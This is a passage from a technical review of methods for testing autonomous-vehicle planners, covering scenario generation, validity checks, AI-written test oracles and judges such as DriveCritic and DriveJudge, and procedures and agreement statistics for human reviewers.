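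For example, one rule applies when the car starts following another vehicle too closely, meaning that it is too close, in the same lane, and behind the other vehicle. Just before that moment, at least one of these three conditions must be false, which leaves seven combinations, four of them physically possible. For each possible combination, STADA creates a graph of the vehicles' relative positions, builds a matching starting scene in CARLA, and plans varied routes that lead towards the precondition. During the drive, it slows down vehicles ahead of the tested car and speeds up those behind, so that they stay close enough to interact.

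Saha and colleagues tried this on eight specifications based on Virginia's driving laws, and on a relaxed version of one of them. Together, the nine specifications have 15 physically possible cases. Two learned driving models, TransFuser and InterFuser, drove the car.

| How they made the scenarios | Cases reached with TransFuser | Cases reached with InterFuser |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in random places | 2 | 3 |
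| Ten times as many vehicles in random places | 5 | 5 |
| ScenicNL, a language-model tool | 2 | 1 |
| STADA | 12 | 12 |

STADA overtook the best random method after 10 to 12 of the 80 simulations. The comparison with ScenicNL is weaker evidence, because that tool ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4 and had one attempt per specification. Only three of its eight programs compiled, and current models might do much better.

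Every method failed to reach the same two cases. The first required two vehicles to enter an intersection in the same 0.05-second interval. With the relaxed version, STADA came within 0.15 seconds of the starting condition for one driving model and 0.40 seconds for the other. The second case required the car to overtake in the oncoming lane. STADA planned the route, but neither driving model followed it. A planner that never overtakes can't break a rule about overtaking, so a tester should record that rule as untested instead of passed.

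Saha and colleagues ran all of this on one simulated map at noon in clear weather, and they counted the cases reached rather than the faults found. The method shows that a rule has had a chance to fail in several different ways, which is useful for an envelope, but it doesn't search for the speeds and distances at which the planner fails.

### Searching for failures

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) generates test scenarios for the planner in version 7.0 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The planner sorts every moment of a drive into one of 14 kinds of scene, such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign, each with its own routines. From the code, Kim and colleagues extracted 80 possible transitions between scenes, including those that stay in the same scene, and found 30 that they could test. They combined these with 32 ways one other vehicle might obstruct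 the car, which gave 712 starting scenarios.

A genetic algorithm then varied the other vehicle's position, speed and manoeuvre, and kept the variants that scored best. The scores were based on how close the two vehicles came and how far the car strayed from the centre and direction of its lane. Three simple test oracles checked for collisions, for a car that stood still too long, and for a car that failed to reach its destination or complete an emergency stop.

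In 20,635 tests, Kim and colleagues found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced by hand to 15 causes. At most 113 were collisions. In the rest, the car got stuck or failed its task, so a search for crashes alone would have missed most of the hazardous behaviours. In one case, the car tries to change lanes before turning right at a stop sign, fails, and calculates a new route. By then its front has crossed the stop line, so the software no longer treats the scene as a stop sign. Only the stop-sign routine can remove the virtual wall that made the car stop, so the wall remains and the car never moves again. Kim and colleagues fixed this fault and three others, and the resulting failures disappeared.

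In the earlier experiment by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, searching for RSS breaches did no better than choosing drives at random. SafePlanner's search was more successful, finding 10 distinct faults in nine hours, compared with 4 for random scenarios. It found 7 when either the genetic algorithm or the set of scenarios built from Apollo's code was removed. But half of this advantage isn't available for a learned planner, which has no readable routines, such as those for stop signs, to build scenarios from. Kim and colleagues also ran SafePlanner with only one other vehicle, always travelling in the same direction as the car, so they didn't test pedestrians or oncoming traffic.

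A search can also look for the point where behaviour changes. Suppose a planner brakes in time when a van cuts in 14 m ahead, but hits it when the gap is 10 m. Repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range narrows the change down to about 6 cm after six steps. DeepJanus, which Riccio and Tonella presented in 2020, looks for such pairs of nearly identical inputs, where the model handles one correctly and fails on the other. A pair is easier to review than a single crash because the reviewer can judge whether the change happens at a reasonable distance. If a careful driver would still have stopped at 11 m and the planner fails at 12 m, the envelope should reject the planner's output at 12 m.

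Laughter (2026), in *SevDiff*, aims to let testers request a near miss of a chosen severity. Severity is measured by time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. Laughter used 468 recorded interactions from an expressway in Nanjing to train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into data in small steps. For requested times of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds, all 900 samples came within a quarter of a second of the target. For a requested time of 5 seconds, only 39% came within half a second.

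The first result is less impressive than it looks. SevDiff produces 12 summary numbers, such as average speed and smallest gap, rather than trajectories. One of the 12 is the requested severity itself, so the model can hit the target by repeating its input. The other numbers don't always make sense. In 3.5% of the samples the smallest gap was negative, which would mean that the vehicles overlapped, and in 5.4% the average danger exceeded the maximum. Laughter acknowledges both problems. A series of tests with steadily shrinking margins would be valuable for an envelope, but someone would first have to turn these numbers into trajectories.

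### Checking that a generated situation is valid

A generated situation has to pass four checks before a failure in it counts against the model.

| Check | Example of a situation that fails it |
|---|---|
| It runs | The car's destination is on a road that it cannot reach |
| It obeys physics | A truck turns through 90° on the spot |
| It could occur | A cyclist rides at 90 km/h on a level road |
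| It still means what its label says | The label is "cut-in", but the van stays in its lane |

These checks matter most when a tester is searching for failures, because invalid inputs often make a model fail. Suppose a tool generates 1,000 images, of which 50 are invalid. If the model fails on 2% of the valid images and 80% of the invalid ones, the tester gets 19 real failures and 40 meaningless ones, so invalid images cause about two-thirds of the failures.

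Software can handle the first two checks fairly well. PlannerForge does so by running every scenario through SUMO and the planner. Preserving the meaning of a scenario is harder. In Gao and colleagues' main set of 200 requests, 42 asked to test a vehicle other than a car, such as a motorcycle or a bicycle. Their planner can only drive cars, so PlannerForge deliberately puts the requested vehicle into the surrounding traffic and gives the planner a car. The resulting scenario runs and obeys physics, but it is mislabelled if a tester files it under the original request.

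No formula defines which situations could occur, so developers often measure how similar generated situations are to recorded data. For instance, Laughter reports that one generated near miss was closer to a real one than 94.6% of comparable real near misses were to each other. Similarity is some evidence of realism, but it is a poor test for very rare events, because even realistic ones don't look much like anything in the recordings.

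Researchers have studied this problem most closely for image classifiers. In 2023, Riccio and Tonella compared automated validity checks with human judgement across several generators and datasets. According to *DEEPNAQQAL*, by Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, that study showed that the automated checks mostly detected how much an image resembled the training data, while people judged whether they could recognise what it showed. One common check uses a network to compress and reconstruct an image, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign that the image is invalid. This check struggled with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, because invalid images often share textures and edges with valid ones and are just as easy to reconstruct.

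Maryam and colleagues trained a validator directly on human verdicts. They used misclassified images from five generators, covering handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet photographs. Their validator agreed with people more often than six existing ones, including checks by language models, and was up to 14% more accurate than the best of them. It also worked on images from generators not used in training. This is good evidence that human labels are worth collecting, though single images are much simpler than traffic, and a version for driving would first need people to label a large set of generated scenes.

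Their definition counts an image as valid if it belongs to the task and experts can give it any of the task's labels, even if that label differs from the original. If a generator alters a handwritten 4 until people read it as a 9, the image is valid, but a classifier that correctly answers "9" fails because the test still expects "4". This is a false rejection, like the one caused by the mirrored arrow. Developers can prevent it by asking people which label they would give the image, as well as whether it is valid.

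### Crashes that no driver could avoid

A scenario can pass all four checks and still be a poor test. Suppose a vehicle ahead holds a steady speed, and the tested car starts with a time to collision of τ seconds. The car needs ρ seconds to respond and then decelerates at b. Braking alone prevents the crash only if the closing speed is below 2b(τ − ρ). The table uses ρ = 0.5 s and b = 8 m/s².

| Time to collision at the start | Closing speed that braking can handle |
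|---|---|
| 0.5 s | none |
| 1.0 s | below 8 m/s (29 km/h) |
| 1.5 s | below 16 m/s (58 km/h) |
| 2.0 s | below 24 m/s (86 km/h) |

If there is no room to steer around the other vehicle, every planner crashes in a test that starts at 0.5 seconds, so the result can't distinguish a good planner from a bad one. An envelope that rejects all collisions has an empty accepted set in this test and falsely rejects even the best possible response. Developers who adjust the planner to pass such tests may only make it more hesitant in other situations.

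The moment at which a simulation starts affects how much time the planner has to respond. SevDiff learned from real interactions, some of which had a time to collision of about 0.5 seconds at their worst moment. If a tester starts the simulation at that moment, the planner loses the earlier time that the real drivers had to respond.

For this reason, a high number of collisions doesn't prove that a generator is good. Gao and colleagues count it as a strength that the planner crashed in 20.0% of PlannerForge's scenarios, against 6.1% for Scenario Factory 2.0, but some of those crashes may have been unavoidable. In a more informative experiment, they ran the planner on 400 scenarios, had a language model change the weights in the planner's cost function, and ran it on the same scenarios again. The collision rate fell from 19.0% to 8.4%, so at least 10.6 percentage points were avoidable with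 different planner settings. The remaining 8.4 points may or may not have been avoidable.

Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by starting the other vehicle at a safe distance and a moderate speed. In one crash they found, the planner had reliable information about a stopped vehicle from about 20 m away and needed only about 6.5 m to stop. The planner was at fault, because the software that smooths its path for comfort prevented it from braking fully. A safe start is weaker evidence of fault in their 20 collisions after a cut-in, because the other vehicle can swerve in front of the car later. Each of those cases would need a similar comparison of the distance available with the distance needed to stop. The scenes in Dash2Sim have the best safeguard, because a person drove through each of them without a crash.

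Not every unavoidable crash should be discarded, however, because the planner may have created the situation. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van, 10 m ahead of the car. With the same response time and braking, a car at 50 km/h needs 19 m to stop and hits the child, while a car at 30 km/h stops in 8.5 m. No planner can pass if the test begins when the child appears and the car is already doing 50 km/h, but if it begins five seconds earlier, a planner can pass by slowing down before the car reaches the van.

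## Letting AI tools propose the verdicts

Each entry in an envelope needs a scenario and a decision about which outputs to accept in it. Generators produce scenarios faster than people can judge every result by hand, so developers also use AI tools to propose verdicts. Some of these tools write conditions that ordinary software then checks. Others, called AI judges, give a verdict on each output directly.

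### Where a verdict gets its authority

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which a language model wrote a test oracle or acted as one. It sorts the oracles by source of authority, meaning what a tester would cite if someone disputed a verdict. The table applies the review's seven sources to a planner that passes a double-parked van.

| Source of authority | What the tester could point to | Studies that mainly rely on it |
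|---|---|---|
| Written specification | A traffic rule about crossing the centre line | 35 |
| Present implementation | What the planner does now, or its existing tests | 17 |
| The language model's general knowledge | The model's impression of normal driving | 17 |
| A person's criteria | A rater's scoring guide for this test | 7 |
| Separate reference | What another planner does in the same scene | 5 |
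| Earlier version | What the previous release did | 2 |
| Obvious malfunction | The software crashes or returns no trajectory | 0 |

In just over half of the studies, the oracle gives a verdict without a specification. These oracles can be used where nobody has written a specification, but a tester has less to cite when a developer challenges the result. When a verdict is based on the model's general knowledge, it can be wrong without any sign of the error.

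Mughal and Bilal present this as an argument about how well a tester can defend a verdict, not as a measurement of error rates. A written specification can still be wrong, as property 2 of ACAS Xu was. They also note that the common label "LLM as a judge" describes only how a verdict is produced. Of the 22 studies that used a language model as a judge, nine relied mainly on the model's own knowledge and eight on a specification.

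### Why present behaviour can't reveal a present fault

Mughal and Bilal use a function that identifies leap years as their running example. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. If the programmer forgets the exception, the function classifies 1900 as a leap year. A language model that writes a test from this code will give "leap year" as the expected result for 1900. The faulty function passes that test, which will fail if somebody later corrects the function.

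The same thing can happen with a planner. Suppose it passes parked vans with a gap of about 40 cm, which is too little if a door opens. An AI tool that derives the accepted set from the planner's logs might accept gaps from 35 to 60 cm. The planner's current plans would all pass, but a safer version that leaves a metre would fail. The envelope can still detect that retraining has changed the planner's behaviour, but it can't show whether the old or the new behaviour is right. Using human drivers' logs instead avoids copying the planner's faults but copies the drivers' bad habits.

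### Conditions learned from labelled data

A tool can also learn conditions from examples with known answers. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) did this for networks that help run computer systems. Each condition pairs a box of inputs with a range of acceptable outputs, the same form as property 1 of ACAS Xu.

AutoSpec uses a decision tree instead of a language model. The tree splits the data with a series of questions, such as whether the last measurement was above a certain value, and the answers along one path through the tree define a box. The accepted output for a box is its most common label if the output is a category, or anything within one standard deviation of the box's average if the output is a number.

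In one task, a network predicts a mobile base station's upload speed from the previous four values. Experts had written conditions for steady trends. For example, if the last four speeds were in bands 0, 2, 4 and 6 on a ten-band scale, the next should be in band 8. Jin and colleagues compared the experts' conditions with three automatic methods on about 792,000 test points.

| Who or what wrote the conditions | Test points covered | True value within the accepted range, where covered |
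|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 41% | 90% |
| A regular grid of boxes | 99.6% | 78% |
| Clusters of similar inputs | 99.9% | 70% |
| AutoSpec | 99.98% | 72% |

AutoSpec covers far more situations than the experts did, but a network that predicted every speed perfectly would still fail 28% of its checks, compared with 10% of the experts' checks. Part of the reason may be the range of one standard deviation, which leaves out about a third of correct values when they follow a bell curve. The simple grid did better than AutoSpec on this task, though it can't handle many inputs. On network traffic with 78 inputs, 99.96% of the points AutoSpec covered had the accepted label, but this fell to 43% on radio signals with 4,096 inputs. A camera image has hundreds of times as many inputs as the radio signals.

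AutoSpec also attaches a guarantee to each condition. With N samples, the true accuracy is at most ε below the measured accuracy with probability 1 − δ, where

ε = √( ln(1/δ) / 2N )

For 50,000 samples and 95% confidence, ε is about 0.55 percentage points. But Jin and colleagues count a condition as accurate on every sample outside its box. A condition that covers 50 of the 50,000 samples and is wrong on all 50 would therefore count as 99.9% accurate. Cheng and colleagues' guarantee for learned recognisers had the same weakness in rare situations. The formula also assumes the condition was chosen before anyone looked at the samples, but AutoSpec measures accuracy on the data that produced the condition.

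*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) describes SpecTRA, which takes its conditions from existing algorithms that do the same job as the network. Engineers can compare these conditions with what they know about the field. Jin and colleagues object that a new task may have no such algorithm. For driving, a rule-based planner could serve as the reference, but a network would then fail if it overtook a van that the older planner would have waited behind.

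### Relations and traffic rules from language models

Language models can write conditions from a description of the task, without labelled data. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025) gives metamorphic relations that GPT-4 proposed for an automated parking system. In one, the tester changes the order of the available parking spots, and the car should still park successfully in a spot consistent with its parking algorithm. A program can check that the car parked. But the relation defines a correct spot using the same algorithm being tested, so a car that always picks a spot that is too narrow would pass.

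Under another relation, the system should adapt its parking strategy when the weather changes. Almost any change in behaviour would satisfy that, so the tester would first have to define what counts as adapting, such as a lower speed on ice. Conditions this loose seem to be common. In Mughal and Bilal's review, 38 of the 83 studies report oracles too weak to catch faults, while 11 report oracles so strict that they reject correct behaviour. Mughal and Bilal caution that these problems may occur more or less often than researchers report them.

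*AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to turn traffic rules into metamorphic relations for driving models. Three testing experts rated on a five-point scale how well each relation matched its rule. In a separate study, people compared 118 pairs of original and altered scenes to check whether the alteration had kept the scene's meaning.

An expert might not put a relation into an envelope unchanged even if it was rated highly for matching a rule, because the rule itself may need an exception. Few studies count how many relations experts would accept unchanged. Most of the studies in Mughal and Bilal's review compared the oracles with ones already known to be right, and 19 had people inspect them. *Towards Generating Executable Metamorphic Relations Using Large Language Models* (2024) used questionnaires and annotation, and describes the work as preliminary.

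According to the review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), TR2MTL, a tool that uses GPT-4, translated German and international traffic rules into temporal logic with 72.91% accuracy. The low end of Harper and colleagues' estimate is five checks per rule. If each check independently had a 73% chance of being right, all five would be right about 21% of the time.

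GPT-4 is several generations old, so newer models may well do better. Researchers are still working on such translations. For example, *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) targets the programming language Prolog, and *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) targets driving requirements for particular scenarios. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) says the quality of AI-written specifications is largely unexamined even for ordinary programs. When a proof fails, it is often unclear whether the specification was wrong or the prover was too weak.

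Software can filter out some bad drafts before a person sees them. In *Generative AI for Specifications*, the research company Galois proposes that a program check candidate specifications for contradictions before a human designer chooses between them. The check won't detect a mistake that the candidates share. For example, two conditions that both forbid crossing the centre line are consistent, but they would prevent the car from ever passing the van.

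A medical project already divides the work similarly. In *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026), GPT-5.2 turned clinical guidelines into logical rules, and clinicians corrected the rules. A solver then checks whether the diagnosis in an AI-written report on a medical image follows from the findings in the same report. The clinicians review the rules once instead of every report. However, a report that describes a tumour as a shadow can still pass, because the solver doesn't check the findings against the image.

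### Choosing between two trajectories

Written rules can misjudge scenes in which a good driver would break one. The recorded human drivers in NAVSIM average only 0.90 to 0.92 on its rule-based score, EPDMS. They lose points mainly for progress and lane keeping. The lane-keeping score drops to zero if the car is more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an AI judge for scenes where a good driver would break a rule.

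They collected 5,730 pairs of trajectories. Each pair contains what the human driver did and an alternative with a different balance of lane keeping and progress, or just a different amount of progress. The judge, a Qwen vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, compares the two like this:

1. It receives a picture stitched together from three front cameras, and a map from above that shows trajectories A and B.
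2. It also receives the car's speed, acceleration and route command, and each trajectory's EPDMS scores for lane keeping and progress.
3. It writes out its reasoning and picks A or B.

The judge first learned to imitate explanations that GPT-5 wrote for 1,100 pairs after being given the preferred answer for each. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the judge for choosing the preferred trajectory.

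In *DriveCritic*, the main author labelled all 1,166 test pairs. For training pairs where lane keeping was at issue, the team assumed that the human driver was right, and GPT-5 chose in the rest. On test pairs where lane keeping was not at issue, GPT-5 matched the author's choices 82% of the time when it had instructions distilled from the labelling guide. This is the closest available figure to an acceptance rate for AI-drafted driving verdicts, though it is based on one person's labels.

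| How to choose between A and B | Agreement with the author |
|---|---|
| Higher EPDMS | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 with the judge's prompt | 55.2% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% |
| Always the human driver's trajectory | 78.2% |

EPDMS does worse than chance because Song and colleagues deliberately chose scenes in which it tends to score human driving wrongly. The last row follows from their counts, since the author preferred the human driver in 912 of the 1,166 pairs. The human's trajectory isn't labelled for DriveCritic, so it can't simply choose it every time. But it may have learned to recognise human driving, which would help it much less when both trajectories come from planners.

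The order of the trajectories also affects the verdict. When Song and colleagues swapped A and B, DriveCritic chose the same trajectory in 81.8% of pairs. A developer could ask for a verdict in both orders and treat a changed answer as undecided. Given that rate of agreement, DriveCritic's accuracies of 76.0% and 76.5% in the two orders imply that it was right both times in about 67% of all pairs. Its accuracy on the pairs with a consistent answer would then be 82%, and people would have to review the 18% of pairs where the answer changed.

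An envelope verdict must say whether an output is acceptable, and even a consistent preference between two outputs doesn't establish that. If A hits the van and B hits a cyclist, the judge still picks one. The judge also can't follow changes over time, such as a traffic light turning red. Song and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that they had only one annotator, so they couldn't measure agreement between annotators.

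### Letting a model choose the rules

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model only to select the rules that make sense in the scene. Ordinary code computes whether the trajectory satisfies them, so the model doesn't have to estimate distances from pictures, which such models do poorly.

The model receives four video frames, each next to a map from above with the trajectory drawn on it. For each of seven EPDMS rules, it answers "Useful" or "Questionable". Code then combines the results:

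score = product of (g s + 1 − g) over the penalty rules × sum of (g w s) / sum of (g w) over the other rules

Here, s is the trajectory's score on a rule, w is the rule's weight, and g is 1 if the model labels the rule useful and 0 if it labels the rule questionable. The penalty rules cover collisions, the drivable area and the direction of traffic. The other rules cover time to collision, progress, lane keeping and comfort.

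Suppose a plan crosses the centre line to pass the double-parked van, leaving a wide gap, and scores 0 for direction and lane keeping and 1 for the other five rules. When all seven rules count, the total is 0 because direction is a penalty rule. If the model marks direction and lane keeping as questionable, the plan scores 1. In a similar test scene, a car moved into the oncoming lane to get around a construction zone. DriveJudge gave it 1.00, while EPDMS penalised it heavily.

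The formula also allows the model to switch off the collision check. The prompt describes this rule as always critical, but the code doesn't enforce that. The training labels can even teach the model the opposite, because any rule, including the collision rule, is labeled "don't use" when it gives a low score to a drive that annotators called reasonable. A developer could prevent this by fixing g at 1 for collisions.

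None of the seven rules covers traffic lights, although the dataset's examples of unreasonable driving include running a red light. Sun and colleagues also tested how well the rules could do if the human labels determined which ones to drop. The resulting verdicts matched the labels 93.8% of the time, so better rule selection alone probably can't remove all the errors.

### How well DriveJudge agrees with people

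To build a dataset, Sun and colleagues searched more than 300,000 clips of human driving for moments that scored badly on the rules. Annotators decided whether the driver had behaved reasonably in the circumstances and briefly explained why. This produced 33,577 two-second windows, of which 15.3% were failures. The test set has 1,083 windows, of which 23.3% are failures.

A judge that accepts everything would be right on 76.7% of the test set, so accuracy alone is misleading. Area under the curve (AUC) avoids this problem. It is the percentage chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen reasonable window higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect judge gets 100.

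| Judge | AUC | Best accuracy at the three cut-offs tried |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50 | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.59 | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 56.61 | 65.7% |
| EPDMS | 57.67 | 66.9% |
| DriveJudge-2B | 77.95 | 83.7% |
| DriveJudge-8B | 78.90 | 84.0% |

With this many windows, chance can easily shift an AUC by two points. GPT-5.4 was therefore no better than guessing, despite its respectable-looking accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 and EPDMS were about equal. DriveJudge was clearly better than all three, but an AUC of 78.90 means that, given one good and one bad window, it ranks the bad one higher about a fifth of the time.

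Much of the improvement comes from training on the human labels. Without that training, DriveJudge had an AUC of 56.13, slightly below EPDMS. A model that gave scores directly, without rules, reached 68.67 after training. The smaller DriveJudge, with 2 billion parameters, reached 77.95 by combining training with rules. A developer who wants such a judge for another country or kind of vehicle would probably have to collect new labels first.

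Every window contains human driving that the rules had already scored badly, so the test measures how well a judge excuses justified rule-breaking but hardly tests whether it can find dangerous driving that the rules miss. Planners may also make mistakes that human drivers never make, and these windows would not include them.

Sun and colleagues also tested DriveJudge on pairs from *DriveCritic*, after removing 304 of the 1,166 test pairs as ambiguous. DriveJudge-8B agreed with the preferred choice in 82.83% of the remaining pairs, and the DriveCritic model in 76.33%. Always choosing the trajectory closer to the human driver's would have been right in 70.53%. Sun and colleagues say that GPT-4 drafted these preference labels and people verified them, but Song and colleagues say that one author labelled the whole test set. If GPT-4 did draft the labels, the people checking them may have let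 its mistakes stand, and the test would then partly reward agreement with GPT-4.

Sun and colleagues scored eight planners, and every one scored higher with DriveJudge than with EPDMS. They take this as a sign that rule-based scores underestimate current planners. But dropping rules that a planner has broken raises its score whether or not the model was right to drop them. Only the third and fourth planners traded places in the ranking, so DriveJudge may matter more for verdicts on individual scenes than for comparing planners. The tests were all open-loop, so they don't show whether a planner with a high DriveJudge score would drive well.

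### What a 90% judge lets through

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs, each consisting of a situation and a planner's output. At the 15.3% failure rate in the DriveJudge data, 1,530 of them are bad. Suppose also that a hypothetical judge correctly labels 90% of the bad pairs and 90% of the good ones.

| | Judge flags the pair | Judge accepts the pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1,377 | 153 | 1,530 |
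| Good | 847 | 7,623 | 8,470 |
| Total | 2,224 | 7,776 | 10,000 |

If people review all 2,224 flagged pairs, they find 1,377 real failures (about 62%) and clear 847 false rejections. The 153 false acceptances are harder to find because they make up only one in 51 of the accepted pairs.

A flag is less likely to be correct when failures are rarer. If only 1% of the pairs were bad, the same judge would flag 1,080 pairs, and 90 of those, or one in twelve, would be bad. Reviewers who clear eleven good plans for every bad one may start clearing the bad ones too.

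### Errors that the tools share

The table gives only an average, and the judge may be much worse at catching some kinds of failure. Suppose 100 of the 1,530 bad pairs involve a plan to drive over a person lying on a dark road, and the judge accepts all 100 because it mistakes the person for a tarpaulin. If it catches 1,377 of the other 1,430 bad pairs, it still catches 90% overall, and the developer can't see from that figure that it misses every case of this kind.

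A planner trained on similar images may make the same mistake and drive on, and the judge will approve. The scenario generator may also rarely propose such a scene, or draw it so badly that no person is recognisable. The scene then never becomes one of the 10,000 pairs, so it isn't counted as a false acceptance. A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two judges that each miss 10% of bad pairs independently would both miss about 15 of the 1,530, but two that miss the same pairs would still miss 153.

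Such overlaps are easy to create by accident. PlannerForge ran on Qwen models, and DriveCritic and DriveJudge are both fine-tuned Qwen models, so a developer who combined PlannerForge with either one would have related models proposing the scenarios and judging the results. Jin and colleagues used the same dataset to train a network and to generate the conditions for testing it. They found faults this way, such as predictions of a sharp fall after a steady rise, but a wrong label in the data could have caused the same error in both the network and the conditions.

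Even checks run by ordinary code can share errors with the planner. DriveJudge's collision rule uses boxes that mark where other road users are. If those boxes came from the same perception model that feeds the planner, a pedestrian the model missed would be absent from both the boxes and the planner's input, and the rule would not flag a plan that hit that pedestrian. The boxes for a test should therefore come from people or from separate sensors.

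Developers can also test the judge by planting faults, for example shifting a good plan sideways until it clips the van. Only 13 of the 83 studies in Mughal and Bilal's review checked their oracles with planted faults, whereas 52 compared them with known oracles. Planted faults only test whether a judge catches mistakes that somebody thought of, so people also have to examine some of the outputs the judge accepted to find mistakes that nobody anticipated.

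## Having people review the envelope

People who check AI verdicts also make mistakes. They disagree about good driving, overlook small details in camera images, and tend to approve whatever the tool proposed. The following procedure limits these errors and makes it possible to measure the rest:

1. The reviewer sees the scenario and the planner's output, but not the AI tool's verdict or what happened next in the recording.
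2. The reviewer marks the output as accepted, rejected or undecided, and gives a reason, such as the rule it breaks.
3. The software reveals the AI verdict and the rest of the recording. The reviewer may change the verdict, and the software keeps both versions.
4. If the reviewer is undecided or disagrees with the tool, a second reviewer judges the output without seeing either verdict.
5. If the two reviewers disagree, they compare their reasons. They can then correct a slip, ask the developers to clarify a rule, or leave the output undecided.
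6. Every change to the envelope gets a version number, an author, a date and a reason.

Keeping old versions of the envelope matters because one decision can affect many entries. If a lawyer finds that local law lets cars cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle, every entry that rejects a plan for doing so has to change. Without the old version, nobody could tell whether a planner's pass rate rose because the planner drove better or because the envelope became more lenient.

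### Who reviews, and what they see

A safety engineer can judge whether a plan leaves enough room to stop, a traffic lawyer whether it is legal, and an experienced local driver whether other people would find it reasonable. It helps to keep these questions separate. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) describes driving data in which each manoeuvre is labelled as safe or unsafe and as legal or illegal. If a car passes the double-parked van by crossing a solid line, the engineer may call it safe and the lawyer may call it illegal, and both may be right. The developers then have to decide whether the envelope accepts safe but illegal plans.

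Reviewers also need to see more than the planner's own view of the scene. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026), 21 people compared pairs of trajectories on the same simplified overhead map that the ranking system used. That is a fair test of the ranking, but such a map omits any pedestrian that the perception model missed.

Camera images solve that problem but make motion harder to judge. In their study of added threats on Waymo's validation scenes, Sun and colleagues gave five annotators six camera views with the trajectories drawn on them, a replay of the previous second and a magnifier. Three were researchers on the project. The other two had trouble working out the car's motion from the drawn lines, and their labels were less consistent. Some annotators also missed a plan drifting towards traffic cones or onto a double yellow line, or thought the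 drift too small to matter. Reviewers should therefore have both camera images and a map.

Training helps too. At first, two of the three researchers labeled about as inconsistently as the outsiders, but they improved substantially after the guidance included more examples. The outsiders never received this training, so the study doesn't show whether ordinary drivers could do as well.

### How often people agree about driving

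In *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues studied this at Motional with 92 simulated scenarios. They simulated a car driving through each scenario in several ways, for a total of 576 drives. Sixty-five people then watched pairs of drives through the same scenario and picked the more reasonable one. Each person had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and passed a test with easy pairs. They cast 40,560 votes on 1,682 pairs, an average of 24 per pair.

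| Share of votes for the more popular drive | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60% | 180 | 11% |
| 60 to 70% | 146 | 9% |
| 70 to 80% | 325 | 19% |
| 80 to 90% | 268 | 16% |
| More than 90% | 763 | 45% |

Almost everyone agreed on nearly half of the pairs, but on about a fifth of the pairs at least 30% of voters chose the less popular drive. The median annotator disagreed with the combined verdict 15.9% of the time. DriveCritic disagreed with Song and colleagues' single annotator 24% of the time, and some of that disagreement may therefore come from the annotator's own preferences rather than from errors by DriveCritic.

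Some splits were over good manners, such as a 13 to 7 vote between two ways of driving near pedestrians on a crossing. Others were over which of two faults was worse. In one pair, one drive came too close to vehicles on the left and the other to vehicles on the right, and 11 of 14 people preferred the same drive. In another, one drive hit a vehicle and the other hit a pedestrian, and 29 of 34 people chose the drive that hit the vehicle. Helou and colleagues acknowledge that their animations didn't always show clearly whether a collision had occurred, so the other five may not have seen it.

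Like DriveCritic's choices, these votes show only a preference. The car broke at least one of the 14 rules in about 96% of the drives, so an even vote can mean that both drives were fine or both were bad.

### Correcting for chance agreement

Two reviewers who accept nearly everything will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. Suppose two people independently review the same 100 outputs:

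| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 82 | 6 |
| First reviewer rejects | 6 | 6 |

They agree on 88 outputs. But each of them accepts 88% of outputs, so if their verdicts were unrelated, they would both accept 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4% and both reject 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4%. That makes 78.9% agreement by chance, before rounding. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

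κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.880 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) = 0.43

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The value here is low because the reviewers often disagree about what to reject. Of the 18 outputs that at least one reviewer rejected, only six were rejected by both.

Kappa also depends on the mix of outputs. If the reviewers had both accepted 44 and both rejected 44, the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76. In an extreme case from *Reliability assessment of the ‘field audit for children’s active transport routes*, a study of streets on the way to school, two auditors agreed 97.4% of the time on one yes-or-no item, but the item's reliability coefficient, a statistic related to kappa, was only 0.388. Developers should publish the full table of verdicts along with kappa.

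The three researchers in Sun and colleagues' study reached 0.71 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. All three appear to have given the same label in 79% of scenes, excluding scenes they marked "not sure". In *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving*, three trained raters watched videos of drivers taking over from an automated system. Their average kappa was 0.67, using a version that counts ratings that are close but not identical as partial agreement. The ratings differed by more than three points in 6 of 66 cases, and the raters discussed those cases to find out why.

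Raters seem to agree more easily under standard conditions. *Validation of Brief Screening Tools to Identify Impaired Driving Among Older Adults* reports a reliability of 0.94 for safety ratings in a 50-minute road test with a fixed scoring procedure. The review *Standardized on-road tests assessing fitness-to-drive in people with cognitive impairments* gives a correlation between raters for another driving test of 0.84 on a closed road but 0.74 on an open one. These statistics aren't directly comparable with kappa. Both tests also rate a driver over a whole drive, whereas people reviewing an envelope have to judge a few seconds of driving in an unusual situation, where agreement is probably lower.

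### What a split means

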